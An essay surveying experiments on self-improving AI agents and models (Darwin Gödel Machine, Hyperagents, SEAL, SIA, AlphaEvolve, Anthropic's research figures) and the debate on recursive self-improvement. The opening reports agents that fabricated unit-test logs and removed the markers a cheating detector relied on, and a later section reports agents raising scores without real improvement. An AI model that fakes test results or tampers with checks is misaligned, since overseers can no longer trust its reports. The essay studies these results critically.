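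The agents sometimes cheated. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in its summary *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent wrote a fake log of unit tests it had never run, then later read the log and took it as proof that its changes worked. The researchers scored agents on avoiding such fabrications. Some agents solved the problem, but others ignored explicit instructions and removed the markers that the detector relied on, and one of these got a perfect score.

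### A better agent or more attempts

An agent that learns to make several attempts and pick the best will score higher, but running the original agent several times could have achieved much of the same gain. Suppose the workshop program drew up five schedules for tomorrow and kept the one with the fewest late jobs. That schedule would probably be better than usual, even though the program had not become better at scheduling. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* draws the same distinction between learning, which makes a lasting change to the system, and scaling, which uses more computation and usually leaves the system unchanged.

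*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares improving an agent's scaffold with making repeated attempts at each task. It tested three models on 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, and gave every method five rounds. When the agents had no tests to check their work against, the original scaffold solved 68.2 per cent of tasks on average in a single attempt. Making five separate attempts and letting the model choose among them raised this to 72.3 per cent. When the five rounds were used to improve the scaffold instead, the average was 67.4 per cent, slightly below the single attempt.

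With tests available, the gap was larger, with repeated attempts scoring 82.0 per cent and the improved scaffold 69.7. The researchers also found that the improved scaffolds were of limited use on tasks that had not been used to improve them. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), which tries to separate the sources of such gains, likewise attributes a large share of them in many settings to overfitting or extra computation.

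In long games with unfamiliar rules, however, revising the scaffold for each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80 per cent on one set of games and 11 per cent on another, for the same budget. Wang and colleagues suggest that such games leave more room for improvement, require more adaptation and give more detailed feedback. Their negative result also came from only five rounds, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents, so it doesn't rule out gains from a longer search. It does mean that a higher score alone is weak evidence that an agent has improved.

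### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine works because editing an agent's code is a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry would be no better at editing itself. The system also decides what to improve next by following a fixed set of instructions written with coding in mind.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent has little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive and the random choice of parents work much as before.

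On coding, Hyperagents did about as well as the original system, going from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on Polyglot. In the same runs, the researchers also tried two other kinds of work: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing the reward code for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on making the robot walk, then were tested on making it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test score of five runs.

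| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes every edit | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review look worse than they are because the first agent failed by not giving its answers in the required format. Some of the early progress was therefore only learning to use that format. Even so, an improver that could change itself did much better than one that couldn't. Its lead over the hand-adapted version is small enough to be chance, so Hyperagents seems to have found on its own roughly the changes a competent engineer would have suggested.

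The improver's most useful inventions were code to track scores across versions and a memory for its own conclusions. In one entry, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. When another version accepted 94 per cent of papers, the improver recorded the overcorrection and tightened the criteria.

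To find out whether the improver had really become better at improving, Zhang and colleagues gave it a new subject, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They measured:

gain = test score of the best of 50 new agents − test score of the starting agent

The researchers also kept the improver fixed during this test, so the result would depend only on what it had already learned. The first meta agent had a median gain of 0. Hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots gained 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing.

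This is the best evidence so far that a system with a frozen model can learn something general about how to improve agents. But the starting agents again scored zero because of the format of their answers, so the test partly measures whether an improver can fix the format. When Hyperagents started from a good human-written grading program, it raised accuracy on the full set of problems only from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

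### Whether later rounds go faster

If improvements compound, a system with a better improver should keep pulling further ahead. Zhang and colleagues ran Hyperagents on the grading task for 200 rounds, again with everything editable. Runs that began with experienced hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. The experienced systems improved faster at first, but the others had nearly caught up by the end, as one would expect from a head start. In all their experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

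The researchers suggest that the fixed tasks and tests may be responsible for the plateau. They also let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run it reinvented a well-known method for balancing promising options against untried ones. Average scores on papers and robots were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the system's own rules and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they give no reason to think that letting the system rewrite this rule would have prevented the plateau.

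*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests compounding more directly. Its system, AIDE², improves the program of an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a higher score. Each version of the agent gets the same amount of money per task, so it can't score higher just by spending more. In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

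The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four benchmarks not used in the run, including one on weather forecasting, a subject it had never practised. Some of its advantage came from using short summaries, whereas the first agent put its entire history into most of its prompts. The summaries made a typical prompt between 7 and 50 times smaller. On a separate set of programming tasks, the share of cases in which the agent cheated by raising its score without a matching real improvement fell from 55 to 32 per cent, although nobody had selected for that.

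The seven successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they didn't come any faster as the run went on. There was no particular reason to expect them to, because the engineers' agent proposed all of them, and it stayed the same while the agent it was improving got better at research.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which two improvers worked separately on the agent from step 47. One was the engineers' agent and the other was a copy of the step-47 agent itself. Both had the same starting point and number of steps, as Luo and colleagues recommend. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average scores were 0.782 with the engineers' agent as the improver and 0.780 with the copy. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because the runs varied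 so much and more runs would have cost too much.

Gains in these experiments have so far accumulated and then slowed. Better improvers reach a given level of performance sooner, but nobody has shown that they eventually reach a much higher one.

### How much depends on the frozen model

The frozen model could explain the slowdown, since a scaffold can only make better use of what the model can already do, but the slowdown alone can't show that this is the cause. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) finds a similar slowdown in AI coding and the same pattern among human programmers before they had AI tools.

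Swapping the model gives more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's full run with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the original agent scored 35.6 per cent and the improved agent only slightly more, 36.8. Here the better model raised the score more than all the self-editing did, and made most of it unnecessary. On SWE-bench, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the improved agent 59.5, so the new model was of little use without the improved scaffold.

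People who think a system must rewrite its code can point out that these agents did rewrite theirs, and that keeping the improver fixed made the results worse. Some of the changes also couldn't have been made in text alone. For example, an instruction to be brief doesn't stop the program around the model from sending it the entire history with every request. Yudkowsky's standard concerns the procedures for learning, remembering and searching. Hyperagents changed how it remembers and part of how it searches, but not the learning rule that had produced the model's weights.

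The same results also support the view that learned representations are enough. As with STOP, nothing below the scaffold changed, and all the improvements were files that an agent wrote after studying its own failures. The most valuable improvements in Hyperagents helped the agent keep notes. But this support is fairly weak, because the frozen model could already program and had been trained on a great deal of text about designing agents. The experiments show that such a model can learn to use its existing knowledge better, but not that it can acquire abilities far beyond those it gained in training.

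If only the improver matters, and not the line between code and representation, the important question is which parts of the improver the agents could not change. In Hyperagents, they could not change the model, the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Of these, only the model resembles a substrate. The researchers chose to restrict the other two, partly for safety and partly to prevent cheating.

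A system can change more than its scaffold. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent raised its score on a test of factual knowledge from 82.0 to 85.0 per cent by editing its scaffold. The edited agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to retrain its own model, which raised the score to 88.0 per cent.

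## Experiments in which AI changes weights, training code and chip-level code

An agent that can write training examples for its own model, as the one in *RSI-Env* did, can change that model's weights. A model can also learn to write such examples well through practice. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare writing them to the way a student rewrites lecture notes before an exam because the new version is easier to learn from.

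### Models that write their own lessons

Their system, SEAL, gives a language model a passage of text and asks it for a "self-edit", which is training material for itself. Suppose the passage says that a workshop moved to Leeds in 1994 after a fire. The model might write that the workshop was somewhere else in 1993, and that a fire caused the move. SEAL then takes four steps:

1. It trains a copy of the model on these sentences.
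2. It asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage.
3. It discards the copy but records which self-edit led to the best answers.
4. It trains the original model to write more self-edits like that one.

In steps 1 and 4, the model selects what to learn from, and gradient descent determines how that changes the weights.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly when it learned one passage at a time and when it learned 200 together.

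| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage itself | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's notes after practice (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training the model on the passage alone taught it almost nothing. Training it on its own notes helped, and practice at writing notes added another seven points, making its notes slightly more effective than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. With 200 passages, practice added only about three points. SEAL's notes overtook GPT-4.1's after two rounds of practice, and later rounds produced smaller and smaller gains, much as in the scaffold experiments.

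In a second test, on visual puzzles, each self-edit was a set of training settings. A small Llama model chose how to vary the example puzzles, for instance by rotating or flipping them, how large a step gradient descent should take, and how many times to go through the examples. After practice, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before. However, the test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. One fixed set of settings designed by people solved all eight.

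SEAL can change the step size (η), which is part of the learning rule, so it modifies a small part of the training process as well as the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that rewrites the scaffold. SEAL allows only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure applies, so it can change η in the gradient descent formula but can't replace the formula.

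As the model learned a series of passages, with a separate update for each, its accuracy on earlier passages also gradually fell, though it never collapsed. Zweiger and colleagues had not trained it to retain what it knew, and they suggest several ways to do so. Forgetting is a bigger problem for a self-improving system than for most, because it could lose its ability to improve itself. By contrast, a scaffold that keeps its lessons in a file can add a new one without changing the rest.

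Another danger is model collapse. Zhang and colleagues describe how models' output becomes less varied when each generation trains on text from the one before. SEAL is partly protected because every lesson starts from a passage that people wrote and every score comes from questions with known answers. But this means SEAL can't train on a passage that comes without questions, unless the model learns to write those too, as its designers suggest.

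### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) let one system change both an agent's scaffold and its weights. The agent, built on the open model gpt-oss-120b, attempts a task. A second agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the records of those attempts and either rewrites the first agent's scaffold or chooses a reinforcement learning method and trains its weights. In each experiment, the second agent started with the scaffold and turned to the weights when progress stalled.

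One of the three tasks was to write a kernel, a small routine that runs directly on a chip, for a calculation used in predicting protein shapes. Another was to match each description of a Chinese criminal case to one of 191 charges, and the third was to fill in missing values in gene activity data.

| Task | Start | Best scaffold | Scaffold and weights | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
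| Criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Kernel (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Gene data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that the scaffold shapes how an agent searches, while weight updates change what the model knows. The scaffold changes were mostly good software engineering. On the kernel task, for example, the second agent added a tool that turned compiler errors into usable feedback. Training the weights then led the model to produce, for the first time, design patterns suited to that chip.

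The experiment is weaker evidence for this division than the table suggests. The researchers never trained the weights without first improving the scaffold, so the experiment doesn't show what weight training could have done alone. Weight training also came last each time and used extra computation. On the legal task, the model earned its rewards by writing classification programs that the system ran on the same test cases used for the final score, so part of the 20-point gain may come from fitting to those cases.

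In the most revealing case, the gene data, almost all of the improvement seems to have come from two lines of code. They rounded the model's estimates to whole numbers and removed negative ones, because a cell can't contain a fractional or negative number of copies of a molecule. Any computer can run those two lines, and a person could have added them to the scaffold in a minute, although Hebbar and colleagues present them as knowledge that no scaffold change had reached. Similarly, the kernel is a text file that runs just as fast whoever wrote it. The new weights made the model more likely to think of such code. This fits the earlier point that, for universal computers, finding a good program is much harder than running it.

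The agent that made all these changes stayed frozen, so SIA got better at its tasks but no better at improving itself. Its designers propose training the agent on the record of its past choices, which they say would make the system genuinely recursive.

### Faster code for training and for chips

The code that trains and runs a model is a level below its weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and a database keeps good versions to show the models later. People choose the program and write the tests, and the Gemini models' weights do not change.

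One of the programs was a kernel that multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers) during the training of Gemini. A chip can't hold such matrices in its fastest memory at once, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one by timing each candidate on real chips. It searched with half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers used and kept the other half for checking. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

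Those two figures allow a rough estimate of how much this kernel matters. If it now does 1.23 times as much work per second, it needs about 19 per cent less time than before, so:

share of training time spent in the kernel ≈ 1% ÷ 19% ≈ 5%

By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version of the kernel would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent. To shorten it further, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up many other parts of training too. It did cut the time engineers needed to tune a kernel from weeks to days.

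Google also used the system for work close to the workshop program's job. It found a short new rule for assigning tasks to machines in data centres, which recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It edited instructions that a compiler had already optimised and that people rarely touch, which sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5 per cent. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's next AI chip, although the engineers' ordinary design tools independently found the same saving.

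A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system in designing its next generation of chips. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, said that one circuit it proposed was so counterintuitive yet efficient that it was built directly into the chip. In two days, the system also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

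AlphaEvolve has also rewritten a learning rule. Researchers gave it the skeleton of a program that uses gradient descent to search for faster ways to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve changed the formula the program uses to update its numbers, added noise to the gradients and redesigned the measure of error. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method previously known for this case, from 1969, needs 49. Here an AI replaced a learning procedure, which is the kind of change Yudkowsky's argument requires. But the program uses that procedure only to search for matrix multiplication methods, and Gemini isn't trained with it.

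Other groups have built agents specifically to write kernels. *AutoKernel* (2026) lists several, with average speedups of about 1.3 to 3.1 times. These averages may overstate the practical benefit. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) warns that a kernel that is faster on a few input sizes often gains much less in real use. The agent in that paper wrote attention kernels for two generations of Nvidia chips, and its designers asked it to be correct in every case and at least match the standard version on average. Several of its most important gains came from outside the kernel, such as removing a copying step that wasted about 38 microseconds on every call.

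### AI systems that do AI research

Tuning a kernel is a small part of building a better model. In late 2025, Weston and Foerster's *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* sorted self-improving systems by what they could change: weights, training data, the objective, the architecture or the code. Ordinary training changes only the weights, and systems like SEAL change the data too. The paper listed only full recursive self-improvement as changing all of these, and called it a theoretical vision. It described AI that rewrites its own code as "still in its infancy".

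Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results from a test that the company repeats with each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

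Claude has also run a whole research project on training. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured success by how much of a gap a method closed:

gap closed = (new method − weak model alone) ÷ (strong model trained on right answers − weak model alone)

Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

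Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real projects when a colleague had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the project had turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Because the researchers picked moments when the person had chosen badly, the results show that models are improving but don't show that they have better judgment than people.

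Anthropic also publishes figures for its research as a whole, which at first seem inconsistent. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI made them about four times as productive. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), however, the company said in its August risk report that AI makes research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

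Part of the answer is that lines of code are a poor measure of progress, as Anthropic acknowledges. The rest may be Amdahl's law again. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that half eight times faster. The whole job then speeds up by:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

Even if the coding took no time, the job would only go twice as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results.

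AI is taking over some of that work too. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's estimate in September. The estimate covers work under human supervision and is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same method gave less than 1 per cent in February. The rise is remarkable, but the figure doesn't measure speed, since it would be the same if Claude worked at the pace of the people it replaced.

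METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length used to double about every seven months. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models managing tasks of up to 27 hours. We would expect progress to speed up if AI were helping to build better AI, but laboratories were also spending far more on chips over the same period, and we can't separate the two causes from the trend alone.

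### Editing itself and building a successor

In SEAL, a model changes its own weights and then runs on the changed weights. When AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of Gemini, the change benefits a later model rather than the Gemini model that proposed it, and the two may or may not count as the same self.

Faster code for running a model, such as an improved attention kernel, can speed up the existing model the same day, so it produces its next proposals sooner. Faster training code helps only after someone trains a new model with it, which takes months for the largest models. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for this slower kind of improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says that Claude can't yet do this.

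Self-improvement by building a successor is slow, but it can still be powerful because it can change every part of the system. The successor can have a different architecture, a different learning rule and weights trained from scratch. SEAL's self-edits can add to what Qwen knows, but they can't increase its number of weights from 7 billion to 70 billion.

### What kind of gain each level brings

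Chip-level changes mostly increase speed. A model trained with AlphaEvolve's kernel learns the same things from the same data, slightly sooner. Changes to the weights add knowledge and skills, which speed can't directly replace. Running Qwen a thousand times faster would not have helped it answer more questions about an unseen passage. Better learning matters most for recursion but is the hardest gain to find in these experiments. The clearest case is SEAL's practice at writing notes, which added between three and seven points.

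A system limited to constant-factor speedups can still become more capable if someone spends the savings on further learning. If a laboratory halves the cost of training, it can train on twice as much data for the same money, and the model will probably know more. Klarna's model trained twice as fast and also improved in quality.

Ranking the levels by the size of these numbers would be wrong, because the starting points differ so much. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup is relative to code that a person could make four times faster in a working day. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent is relative to a rule that experts had already tuned, in a program that is very expensive for Google to run. SIA includes both kinds of comparison for a single kernel, which was 12 times faster than the version from the scaffold stage but took only 12 per cent less time than the best earlier kernel. Percentage points on a quiz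 can't be converted into either kind of speedup.

### Whether a network can rewrite itself with insight

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that finds the flaws in its own memory algorithm and writes a better one. No system described here changes its weights this way. SEAL's weights change by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers without any explanation of what they do.

In 2023 a sceptic on LessWrong argued that this will remain the case for a long time, and that Yudkowsky's kind of self-improvement largely doesn't apply to neural networks. Nobody designs the inside of a trained network; training searches for weights that work, and the result isn't neatly divided into parts with separate jobs, as a well-written program is. The sceptic doubted that even good tools for examining networks would allow the kind of repairs that are routine in ordinary software.

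The sceptic also argued from cost. An AI can help to train a better successor, but the largest training runs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. If each equal improvement needs a larger run than the last, the loop will be slow and expensive, unlike a program rewriting itself in memory. The sceptic thought a very advanced AI might eventually take apart and reorganise its own mind, but only long after AI had become powerful enough to transform or endanger the world.

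A model's size is also an obstacle. Zweiger and colleagues note that a model can't read all its own weights as input. If each of Qwen's 7 billion weights took one token, they would fill a million-token input 7,000 times.

Zhang and colleagues think that a system needs a usable description of itself. They start from John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. He thought that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while larger ones could build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. His self-reproducing machine had two parts, a builder and a tape describing the whole machine.

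A program can contain such a description, as the Gödel machine does, by including instructions for printing its own text. The trick works in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself. Zhang and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this trick to build a program that recovers its own text and runs a copy of itself inside a simulated machine to test changes before adopting them. They call this ability introspection and propose a threshold like von Neumann's. A system with introspection might keep improving unaided, while without it improvement may remain partial, depend on outside scaffolding or decay.

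They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". A model can often estimate whether it knows an answer, but it is far from being able to simulate its own workings. They suspect the causes include the model's limited access to its own weights and the limited number of steps it can compute in one pass.

The threshold is a hypothesis based on an analogy, and its authors offer no way to measure how far a model is from it. They also say that their conclusion about today's models comes from examining how those models work, not from the mathematics. Evolution built the human brain without a self-description, and SEAL made its small gains without one. Introspection might make self-improvement faster and more reliable without being necessary for it.

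Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument can better answer the sceptic by saying that an AI doesn't have to understand its weights, because the learning rule that produced them is ordinary code. Gradient descent fits on one line, and an engineer can read a whole training program in a few days. An AI that understood learning well enough could write a better program and train a new network with it, or even design a different kind of mind whose parts it did understand.

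Experiments since 2023 give this reply some support. AI systems now edit training code much as engineers do, by reading it, forming ideas about what is slow or wrong, and testing those ideas. The sceptic seems to have been right about the weights but too quick to conclude from this that insight would play little part. So far, though, the gains have mostly come from making existing ways of learning faster rather than replacing them with better ones.

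The objection that retraining is slow and expensive is harder to answer. An AI that understood its own weights well enough to edit them might install an improvement in minutes. One that works through its training code has to train a network to get the full benefit, which for the largest models still takes months and a great deal of money. Speedups in training would shorten the wait, and the 52-fold result suggests that they can be large where nobody has yet looked hard for them. In code that experts have already spent years on, the best-documented saving is 1 per cent.
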